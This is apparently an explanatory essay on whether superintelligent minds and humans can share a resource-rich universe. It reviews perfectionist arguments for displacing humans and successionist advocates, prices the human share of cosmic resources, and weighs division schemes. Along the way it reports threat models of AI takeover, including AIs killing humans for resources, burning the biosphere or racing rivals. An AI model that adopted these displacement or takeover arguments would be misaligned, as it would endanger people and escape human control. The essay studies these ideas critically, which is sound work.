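# Can superintelligent excellence and human flourishing coexist in a universe of abundant resources?

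## Why would anyone think the highest excellences require displacing humans?

In moral philosophy, perfectionism is the view that what is ultimately good is the development or exercise of excellences, which are achievements and capacities such as deep knowledge, great art and difficult accomplishment. Perfectionists hold that these are good in themselves, whether or not they bring anyone pleasure. The view goes back at least to Aristotle, and most of its defenders have had human beings in mind. But if machines come to know and accomplish far more than people can, and both draw on the same matter and energy, a perfectionist seems to have a reason to want the machines to have all of it. One reply is that there would be enough for both. A civilization that spread beyond the Earth would have so much matter and energy that humanity could live on a tiny share, and nobody would have to die, or lose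 what they live on, to make room for greater minds.

Philosophers call two things compossible if they can exist together in one world. Two things can each be possible without being compossible. For example, a valley may have room for a village or a reservoir but not both, though a second valley would remove the conflict. Human flourishing is clearly possible, and many people now think that minds far greater than ours are possible too. The dispute is over whether the two are compossible, and how far that depends on the amount of resources available.

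### What perfectionists value

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whose 1993 book *Perfectionism* did much to revive the view, separates a narrow version of it from a broad one. On the narrow version, a good human life develops the properties that make up human nature, which Hurka thinks include our physical powers, our capacity for knowledge and our capacity to form and carry out plans. On the broad version, knowledge and achievement are good independently of human nature. A perfectionist who cares only about developing human nature has no reason to prefer machines, however brilliant. The argument for displacing humans therefore needs the broad version, or a narrow one that extends to whatever nature a machine has.

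*Games and the Good*, a paper in two halves by Hurka and Tasioulas, uses games to examine why difficult accomplishment might be good apart from its useful results, since the results of games are usually worthless. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid carrying it there. In his half, Hurka argues that the goal and the rules together make success difficult, and that this difficulty is one source of value. He finds further value in the golfer's choosing the game because it is difficult. Since the goal is trivial, he concludes, all the value lies in the process. Tasioulas disagrees with this emphasis on difficult achievement, and argues that play is the primary good in games and achievement is secondary.

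Philosophers also disagree about what difficulty is. Hurka measures it by how complex or physically challenging a task is and how much skill and ingenuity it takes. On a rival account, it depends on how intense the effort is and how long it lasts. The two measures mostly agree for humans, but a tireless machine that solved a very hard problem without strain would score high on Hurka's measure and perhaps low on the other.

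### Nozick's monster

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the greatest total well-being. The monster gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If a loaf of bread gives a person one unit of well-being and the monster a thousand, each loaf handed to the monster raises the total by 999. Ordinary people benefit less from a tenth loaf than from the first, so utilitarians usually favour spreading resources around. But the monster benefits just as much from every loaf, so utilitarianism seems to require us to keep handing them over until everyone else has starved, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

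Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. He added that a large enough population could have the same effect as one such life, since population size has no conceptual limit. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, start from this exchange and argue that population size is only one of several ways artificial minds could outdo us.

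A perfectionist version of the utility monster would turn resources into excellences, rather than well-being, so much better than humans do that perfectionism seems to favor giving it everything. Parfit's doubt that we can imagine such a being is less forceful here, because we can describe a body of mathematics that no human could follow, or a project that took a thousand years to plan, even though we cannot picture a pleasure a million times as intense as our best. A perfectionist also doesn't need to show that the monster is happy. It is harder to say whether it must be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed machine could be, and note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

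### Why artificial minds might do so much better

Shulman and Bostrom consider the term "utility monster" pejorative and prefer "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They describe nine ways a digital mind could become one. Some involve pleasure or easily satisfied desires and are of little interest to a perfectionist. The most relevant here is based on objective list theories, which hold that a life goes well to the degree that it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. These goods are judged by an external standard and do not depend wholly on how the subject feels.

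Many of those goods have no obvious upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom draw on an account from Hurka and Tasioulas, on which an achievement is valuable to the degree that it results from the exercise of practical reason. On this account, the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. Shulman and Bostrom say it is easy to conceive of digital "super-achievers" that pursue more and more elaborate projects without losing motivation or attention. Superintelligent machines could also cultivate intellectual virtue beyond the human range. A mind that began life with extensive moral knowledge and never wanted to do wrong could likewise exceed that range in moral virtue.

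Their subject is well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hurka's subject is what is good simpliciter, rather than good for someone, and the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein notes that Hurka would understand the competing theories as being about that too. The difference matters little for the comparison with machines, because intricate plans and wide knowledge count in favour of a super-achiever on either reading.

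A case for displacing humans requires minds that are better per unit of resources, not just better. Shulman and Bostrom's other paths support such a case. Digital minds would not need human housing or transport and would not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 times as many months of thought. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than ours, perhaps millions, though doubling the speed takes roughly twice as much hardware at first and more than that near the limits of technology.

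Human-sized minds may also be an inefficient use of hardware. If a mind's value grows more slowly than the hardware it needs, a fixed stock of hardware yields the most value by running vast numbers of tiny minds, and if value grows faster, by running a few giant ones. Minds of human size would come out best only if there were some threshold or kink close to our own scale, a coincidence Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious. Even then, the human brain would be an unlikely optimum, because much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, and blind people are no less aware without it. Their argument concerns welfare, awareness and moral status. Since a thousand mediocre symphonies do not add up to a great one, there is perhaps more reason to favor giant minds when the goal is excellence.

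None of this implies that a machine's interests would count for more than a human's. Shulman and Bostrom use a separate term, super-patient, for a being with superhuman moral status. An hour of pain in a super-patient would matter more than an hour of the same pain in a human. If the machine is only a super-beneficiary, the two hours matter equally, and its advantage is that it gets more good out of each kilowatt-hour. Whether super-patients are possible is controversial. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes that the phrase "full moral status" suggests a fuel gauge that tops out at the human level, and he asks whether something might stand above us as we stand above a frog. The case for displacement doesn't depend on the answer, because equal status and superior efficiency are enough to start it.

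In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds and AI, forecasters and philosophers, about whether and when digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, might be created. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will have created one by 2100. Respondents were also asked to assume that the first arrives by 2040, and to estimate how much of all digital-mind welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

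The doubters cited technical barriers, the lack of any commercial motive to build such minds, and the possibility that welfare does not scale with computing power. Some thought the idea of a thousandfold capacity incoherent. These doubts are weaker for super-achievers than for super-beneficiaries, because firms can profit from machines that discover and accomplish things but cannot sell a machine's bliss. The ten-year horizon is also very short compared with the time it would take to settle other galaxies. And respondents did expect the number of digital minds to grow quickly, with a collective welfare capacity equal to that of a billion humans within five years by the median estimate. Growth in numbers is Parfit's route to a utility monster. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already take digital minds seriously.

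### The displacement argument

Displacement here means the death, extinction or dispossession of humans so that other minds can use what humans used.

1. The highest excellences matter most.
2. Artificial minds can realize those excellences far better than humans can, per unit of resources.
3. Whatever resources humans use, those minds must go without.
4. So humans should give way.

The closest published version of this argument is about better lives rather than excellences. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we have a strong moral reason to provide a significantly better world for future generations if we can do it with comparatively little sacrifice. Shiller adds that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, and concludes that we should engineer our own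 extinction so that our planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives. This argument considers the resources of only one planet, where land used to grow food for people can't be used for solar panels to power artificial creatures.

A critic can object early in the argument that value might always be value to someone. If so, it is confused to claim that excellences matter most from no one's point of view. The journalist Sigal Samuel makes this objection in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A critic might also say that minds that do not yet exist cannot be deprived of anything. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of this kind, that morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. This principle would excuse us from creating super-beneficiaries, but it would not help once they exist. It is also hard for a perfectionist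 to accept, because if excellence is good in itself, a world that could have contained more of it is worse for having less, even if nobody has lost anything.

According to the reply from abundance, (4) does not follow from (3), even granting all three premises. Humans do use resources that greater minds could have used, but that doesn't mean humans should give way, because the amount may be tiny compared with what those minds would have anyway. Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose a compromise that leaves 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries.

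A strict maximizer will reject this reply because, by premise (2), super-achievers would get more out of the last 0.01% than humans would, however small that share is. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that, assuming perfect compliance, simple utilitarianism would require us to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and to let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. A perfectionist who ranks excellence lexically above human goods, so that any gain in excellence outweighs any loss of human goods, reaches the same conclusion. The reply is more likely to persuade people who think the size of a loss affects what one may do to prevent it.

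### Who wants humans to give way

Few people make the argument in this pure form. Advocates of artificial successors discuss consciousness, intelligence and moral value together, and they disagree about what should happen to humans.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, hosts symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes him defining this as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer that it, not humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. Torres is hostile to Faggella, but Faggella is about as blunt when speaking for himself. In an interview with the journalist John Koetsier, *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he calls the rise of minds beyond ours the great moral good, though he also says that a worthy successor will not come automatically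 and that racing towards it would be reckless. He suspects that humans must "attenuate". The most he hopes for is that our uploaded minds might get a "sugar cube of compute", where they could live through a trillion simulated years of bliss until the great intelligence finds a productive use for the hardware. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, reports him wishing for "a nice way of bowing out".

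The sugar cube is a human share, and about as small a share as anyone could ask for. Faggella evidently does not think that keeping humans would take many resources. But he calls the arrangement charity, and he accepts that the charity will end. Shiller's case depends on scarcity, whereas Faggella expects us to go even though we would need little, so abundance alone would not change his mind.

Others go further and welcome human extinction. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when a journalist asked Turing Award winner Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. At Faggella's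 New York symposium in September 2025, Samuel sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive, on the grounds that AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. The symposium also included transhumanists, who want humanity to continue in a heavily modified form.

It is hard to say how many people hold this view. Samuel and Torres both deny that it is fringe. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks few people hold it, but says in remarks reproduced in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that those few are in positions of great influence. All three are judging from the people they meet and read. Some of those people may be conceding something milder than displacement. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes AI insiders who regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. Losing control of the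 future is a serious loss, but people can live under a ruler, so giving up power does not by itself displace them.

Some people want the greater minds to exist without wanting humans gone. An essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought suggests a deal in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses the term "the coexistence view" for the hope of keeping both humans and greater minds. Torres thinks this view is wholly implausible because humans would keep using up finite resources that posthumans could put to purposes the posthumans thought better.

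Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is a less clear case. Torres quotes one of his remarks as evidence of "pro-extinctionism". In it, Yudkowsky says he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring about superintelligences who care about one another and enjoy being alive. If there are enough resources for both, sacrificing humanity is not the only way, and the remark gives no reason to do it.

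## How much would it cost to sustain humanity?

The human share is the part of all reachable resources that a civilization sets aside to sustain humanity. Its size depends on how much of human life we want to keep and how many resources we can reach. The Sun is a good place to start, because we know its output well and nearly everything humans eat or burn comes from its light.

### Earth's share of the Sun

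The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By the time this light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius (d) of 150 million kilometres and an area of 4πd². Earth catches a disc of it with a radius (r) of about 6,400 kilometres and an area of πr². Earth's fraction is therefore r²/4d², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website.

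Humans use very little of even that. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the power that humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts, or 1/14,000 of the sunlight on Earth and roughly three parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. Our bodies need even less, at about 100 watts per person, or 800 billion watts for eight billion people. Feeding people takes much more sunlight than that, because growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but Earth has plenty to spare.

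A civilization that never left the solar system could therefore leave Earth all of its sunlight and still have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output for other purposes. Shiller's case for replacing humans considered only one planet's resources, but there is little conflict over energy even if the Sun is the only star available.

### The size of the reachable universe

The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. Because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, even light that left Earth today would never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe, and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with a combined power output of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. We can see out to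 46.4 billion light years, because light from the most distant regions set out when they were far closer to us, but we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

Published counts of the reachable galaxies differ considerably. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that a civilization could send probes to about 4.1 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about what humans might keep if AIs take control of the future, uses their figure. Ord's count is nearly five times larger, for two reasons. First, Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes leave at 99% of the speed of light and then coast. Cosmic expansion gradually slows them, so they travel no further than about 13.3 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius has a little over half the volume of Ord's. Second, Ord uses a later estimate of galaxy density,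 which is more than twice the density Armstrong and Sandberg derive from a count of bright galaxies.

Nick Bostrom, Shulman's co-author, has used a much larger round number, writing that a hundred billion galaxies would remain for other uses if humans kept only the Milky Way. That is too high for the reachable universe at either of the densities above. It is close to the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at 170 billion.

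Spacecraft speed matters more than any of these disagreements. Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes could reach 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed, but only 116 million at 50%. Ord's spacecraft do better because he allows them to regain speed, but the volume they can reach still grows with the cube of their speed. A civilization limited to a tenth of light speed would therefore get a thousandth of the matter it could get at light speed. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way.

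These figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Measurements so far fit that assumption but do not rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration faded enough, there would be no finite limit on the number of galaxies within reach. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave much less time for anything. Other civilizations may also claim some of these galaxies. If they took 999 in every thousand, each fraction given below would be a thousand times larger. A planet or a star would still be a minute share of the total, but a whole galaxy would start to be a significant one.

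### A price list

Keeping humans as uploads, meaning digital emulations of their brains, would take the fewest resources. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet outside would take more. A civilization could give up still more by preserving Earth, leaving the whole solar system alone, or giving humans the Milky Way.

In the table, the running cost is the power each option uses divided by the starlight of the reachable universe. The full cost also includes what the rest of the civilization loses by expanding more slowly.

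| What humans keep | Running cost | Full price, as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Life as uploads | Depends on the hardware | About 1 in a trillion, possibly less |
| Life in shelters | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for their bodies alone | More than uploads, less than Earth |
| Earth and its sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Probably under 1 in a billion |
| The solar system | 10⁻²⁰ | Up to about 1 in a billion |
| The Milky Way | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion, plus any delay |

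The estimates of the total resources needed for uploads, shelters and Earth come from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asks how many people would die if AIs seized power. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he offers the figures as guesses without deriving them. They hold up well when checked against Ord's cosmology, as the next part of this section shows.

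It is harder to estimate how much an AI would give up by sparing the solar system, because the Sun is valuable for its matter as well as its light. *on eating the sun* argues that an advanced AI would dismantle the Sun, probably within 10,000 years, because computers take mass to build and the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. On this view, letting the Sun burn is wasteful. But there are at least 10²¹ other stars. One commenter replies that a civilization could build a good industrial base from a swarm of solar collectors too sparse for anyone on Earth to notice, then send probes to dismantle the neighbouring stars if it wanted to. The commenter guesses that sparing the Sun would lose "at most a few years".

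The share of resources given up by reserving the Milky Way for humans depends on how it is measured. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion galaxies on Ord's figures, but it accounts for about a billionth of the starlight because it is brighter than most. Reserving it need not delay expansion elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if a probe's self-replicating part weighs only 30 grams, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes at every reachable galaxy, even with the design that uses the most energy. A civilization could launch them from one star and leave the rest of the galaxy to humans. With a 500-tonne payload, the same launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, so the argument depends on small probes.

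The options that use the fewest resources do not clearly avoid displacement. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without their consent as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. People who survive in a shelter after the oceans have boiled have been dispossessed, because they have lost nearly everything they lived on. A scheme discussed in the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* would use even less: a superintelligence keeps genetic data and internet archives and restarts humanity later. As the author says, this kills everyone now alive. If the argument from abundance is that nobody need be displaced, the relevant figure is the share of resources needed to preserve Earth. That share is still very small, at under a billionth, though it may be a thousand times what uploads would need.

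### What a year of delay costs

Supplying Earth with sunlight takes about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe, but Greenblatt allows for a share of up to 10⁻⁹, some twenty orders of magnitude higher. He thinks the main drawback of keeping humans alive is probably slower industrial expansion.

Every year, galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe pass out of range for good. Ord calculates that delaying departure by a year would lose about three of them, or one part in five billion of the total. A million-year delay would lose about 0.02%, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be reachable. The proportions are much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light.

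These figures let us convert Greenblatt's estimates from shares of the reachable universe into lengths of delay. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, so a billionth equals about five years of delay, and a trillionth less than two days. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so his upper limit of a billionth for preserving Earth leaves room for a longer delay. Measured by number of galaxies, giving humans the Milky Way would use about the same share as a four-month delay would lose.

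A month's delay would still lose a quarter of a galaxy, which is tens of billions of stars if the galaxy is anything like ours. That is a small fraction of the total, but it may not be a small loss. The best-known attempt to estimate the loss from delay in absolute terms is Bostrom's 2003 argument about astronomical waste. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain 10¹³ stars, and supposes that the resources of each could support 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once, so a century's delay would forgo 10³⁸ lives of a hundred years each, or about 10²⁹ for every second. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

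Bostrom argues that someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up less than 1% of the time available. Reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity's potential is destroyed or permanently curtailed, by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord says in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, and he measures it by the galaxies that move out of reach rather than by the time that passes unused. On his figures, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1%, which favors even more patience.

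This reasoning applies to excellences as well as to lives, as long as their total grows with the resources available. Suppose a perfectionist wants to remove humans to start a month sooner. That month is worth one part in 60 billion of the project's value. If the attempt raised the chance of the whole project failing by more than that, it would do net harm even by the perfectionist's own standard. A war against humanity or a hasty mistake could easily add more risk than that.

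### The early conflict over Earth

Sustaining humanity would slow expansion most at the beginning, when all the factories, power stations and mines are on Earth. A civilization that wanted to expand as fast as possible would keep doubling its industry there, and the waste heat and pollution would make the planet unlivable long before stars became scarce. To avoid this, it would have to build more slowly or move the dirtiest work into space earlier than it otherwise would.

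In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would have reason to use everything at hand, including plants and animals as fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The extra energy might let the AI think faster, develop technology sooner or launch quicker probes, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. Soares adds that the AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun. Surrounding the Sun with collectors would freeze Earth even if the AI had not burned the biosphere.

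Soares's figure gives a rough estimate of how much the fuel is worth. Even if every square metre of Earth, including oceans and deserts, held ten days' worth of sunlight, the total would equal less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. That is negligible to a civilization with a working swarm of solar collectors, but a great deal to one with only today's industry, because it would run human civilization at its present rate for almost 400 years. The biosphere is therefore valuable as fuel only for a short time, before large solar collectors exist.

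In a comment replying to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He estimated that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by only hours or days if AI develops as abruptly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with even this delay. He thought the by-products of rapid industrialization were much more likely to kill humans than an AI's need for fuel.

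Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors helps show why the delay could be short. They would start with a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the energy to mine material for more collectors, which would power more mining. Although each round of processing takes five years, dismantling Mercury takes just over 31, and most of the material is removed in the last four. Once the first self-expanding factory is running on another planet, Earth's contribution soon becomes unimportant. If protecting Earth delays that first factory by a month, every later stage also happens a month late, however large the industry becomes.

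Soares also argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than guarding against this. Guarding would take resources that Greenblatt's estimates don't obviously include. Christiano answered that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humans. Even if a serious inconvenience meant losing everything, the remaining risk would add at most a billionth of the civilization's resources to the expected loss. Another commenter suggested that every human could have several superintelligent police, since they would use little energy compared with a human body.

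All these estimates of delay are guesses by people who follow AI closely, and nobody has modelled an industrial expansion that works around a living planet. But the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. Even if preserving Earth delayed expansion by a thousand years instead of a month, only one in five million of the reachable galaxies would be lost.

### When the bill stops being small

The prices above are for a human population that stays roughly its current size. If it instead grew by 1% a year and each person kept using as much power as people do today, humans would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth after a little under 1,000 years. They would need the Sun's entire output after about 3,100 years, the power of every star in the Milky Way after about 5,700, and that of the whole reachable universe after just under 8,000. They could not travel fast enough to use most of that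 power, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which steady percentage growth eventually overtakes. At 0.1% growth, each stage would take ten times as long, which is still very short compared with the life of a star.

Today's low average birth rates may not last, since the descendants of people who have large families make up more of each generation. The commenter who wanted to spare the Sun observes that natural selection favours the groups that most want to have children on Earth, so these groups won't die out in 10,000 years and people will still want the planet. Abundance can support a very large human population, but not one that grows without limit. Someone would have to cap either the population or the human share of resources, and if only the share were capped, a growing population would have less for each person. The same applies to uploads, which could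 multiply much faster because a copy doesn't need a childhood.

People may also want to become more than human. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live very well on a tiny allotment of resources but can never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AIs, because that would take enough matter to be a significant loss even for a superintelligence. The allotment also has to last over immense spans of time, as the stars burn out and the remaining sources of energy run down, which limits how long a civilization of a given size can continue.

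Competing parties could lose a lot by protecting Earth, even if humans asked for nothing more. Christiano's claim that a few days matter very little applies to a society as a whole, but a single party racing against others might gain a far larger share of the total by moving a few days sooner. For example, if two rivals each double their industry every month, and one waits a month to protect Earth, its industry will be half the size of the other's from then on. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt likewise lists an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases where a slight wish to keep humans alive would not be enough. If the rivals could all commit to the same delay, none would fall behind, and each would again lose very little.

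The remaining exception is a mind that heavily discounts the future. If it values everything 5% less for each year of delay, waiting a month loses it about 0.4% of all it hopes to gain, some 250 million times what it loses in galaxies. Distant galaxies are also worth practically nothing to it, because even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to reach half of them. Such a mind cares mostly about what it can do with nearby matter in the next few decades, and Earth is a large part of the matter it could use immediately. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power and more reason to make deals with humans. Perfectionism gives no obvious reason for such impatience, since a proof or a symphony is just as excellent if it arrives a month later.

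## How could the universe be divided between humans and greater minds?

If greater minds would give up so little by leaving Earth alone, one solution is to give humans part of the universe and greater minds the rest. Several writers have proposed ways to do this, but they disagree about how much humans should get and whether an authority would impose the division or the parties would agree on it themselves.

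### A galaxy for humans

Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while considering what goals people should give a machine far more capable than they are. One option is to tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom worries that the answer might be bad for us. Suppose the machine concluded that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn every galaxy it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to yield the most pleasure. Simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

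Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way as a preserve and let the machine have the other galaxies. Humans and other animals could live in the Milky Way for billions of years and develop into something more than human. The machine would still achieve what he calls a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". It would get more than 99.99999999% of the galaxies, even on Ord's count of 20 billion rather than Bostrom's hundred billion.

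The moral theory in this example does not permit the preserve, because if an act is right only when nothing better is available, holding back even one galaxy is wrong. Bostrom accepts this, and says that people who prefer the preserve do not give morality absolute priority, though they may still give it great weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that they give it even great weight. He objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that what happens in other galaxies has no bearing on what we give up in this one. The preserve therefore depends on whoever sets the machine's goals being willing to settle for slightly less than the best.

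A perfectionist could accept the same division, with knowledge and achievement filling the other galaxies instead of pleasure. Copying would be less useful, though, because a second copy of a proof adds little to what anyone knows, whereas a second batch of hedonium may be worth as much as the first. A perfectionist might therefore want the galaxies to work on different things, or to join in one immense project. If a project needed every galaxy, the preserve would ruin it. But distance makes such projects hard to coordinate. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to get back. Most great projects would probably stay within a galaxy or a small group of them, in which case the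 perfectionist would lose one project among billions to the preserve.

The perfectionist would also keep some of the value in the Milky Way, because its inhabitants would go on discovering and making things, and some might grow into greater minds themselves. The perfectionist would lose only the difference between what these inhabitants achieve and what the best possible minds would have achieved in the same space.

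Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and some region around it for the life already here, and optimizing the rest of the accessible universe for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be, what to optimize for and what should happen inside the preserve. They argue partly that the preserve would be insurance. If the optimizers mistakenly filled the universe with something worthless, such as smiley faces, there would still be value on Earth. Perfectionists have reason to want this insurance, because they could easily be wrong about which excellences matter, or about whether a machine must be conscious for its achievements to count.

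Baum and Owe also suggest that the division might be more than a compromise. If existing things have some value that replacing them would destroy, Earth has much more of it than a lifeless planet because of its biosphere, so it could be best to preserve Earth and optimize everything else. They find the overall case for the division strong but not definitive, because they cannot rule out the strict maximizer's view.

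The greater minds might eventually need a preserve too. If they settled the nearest galaxies and then discovered how to build even better minds, the displacement argument would imply that the first generation should give way to the second. Baum and Owe suggest leaving the earlier minds where they are and using the improved design further out, which could produce successive shells of better minds. Any mind that expects to be surpassed has some reason to favour a rule that protects existing inhabitants.

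### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives humans everything, and policy B gives the super-beneficiaries everything. Policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They judge each policy by total well-being and by what an ordinary human would want.

If the aim is to maximize total well-being, B is best and C is about 99.99% as good. This assumes that value is proportional to resources, so giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources loses a ten-thousandth of the value. The loss would be slightly smaller than that, because humans would also get some well-being from their share.

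From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be more than 90% as desirable, because even C would make people astronomically rich. On Ord's figures, 0.01% of the starlight in the reachable universe is about 4 × 10⁴² watts. Divided among eight billion people, that is more than a million times the Sun's output for each person. Policy A would give each person about 13 billion times the Sun's output, but most people would probably have little use for the extra energy.

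The 90% figure is a guess, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the power humanity controls is equally valuable. Starting from today's 12 trillion watts, policy A would give humanity about 33.5 tenfold increases and policy C about 29.5, so C would provide 88% of A's improvement. Many people's wants level off much sooner than this, so they would rate C higher.

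A 0.01% share is small, but it is ten million times as large as Bostrom's preserve of one galaxy in a hundred billion. On Ord's count, policy C would give humans about two million galaxies. The difference between the two shares matters little to the super-beneficiaries, who get at least 99.99% either way, or to people who want to live much as we do now, who would have no use for a second galaxy. A population growing by 1% a year would outgrow even the larger share only about 1,200 years after it outgrew the Milky Way. The extra galaxies would matter most to people with large but limited ambitions, such as those who hope to become greater minds themselves.

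Policy C gives a fixed share to humans as a group. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a universal basic income to show what could go wrong without a fixed share. If digital minds multiply quickly and have the same claim to the income as we do, an equal payment for everyone would fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind might manage on it. A system that spent money wherever it did the most good would be no better for us, because it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before it funded a day of life for a human.

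To avoid this, a society would have to favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how fast digital minds may reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that restricting reproduction could be fair, since we would probably accept similar limits if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. They also think privileges for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise. They compare this to the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

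Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to greater minds, and giving both a share. They conclude that it is attractive to make the first two outcomes less likely in order to make sharing more likely. Doing so hedges against moral error, respects people's different values, and gives the two sides less to fight over. They consider it harder to stop one side from violating the other's interests later than to describe a future in which both do well.

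### Trade between moral views

Someone would need a great deal of power to impose the preserve or policy C. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers how people with different values might reach a similar division by trading. In a moral trade, each person agrees to an exchange because it improves the world by their own standards. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering.

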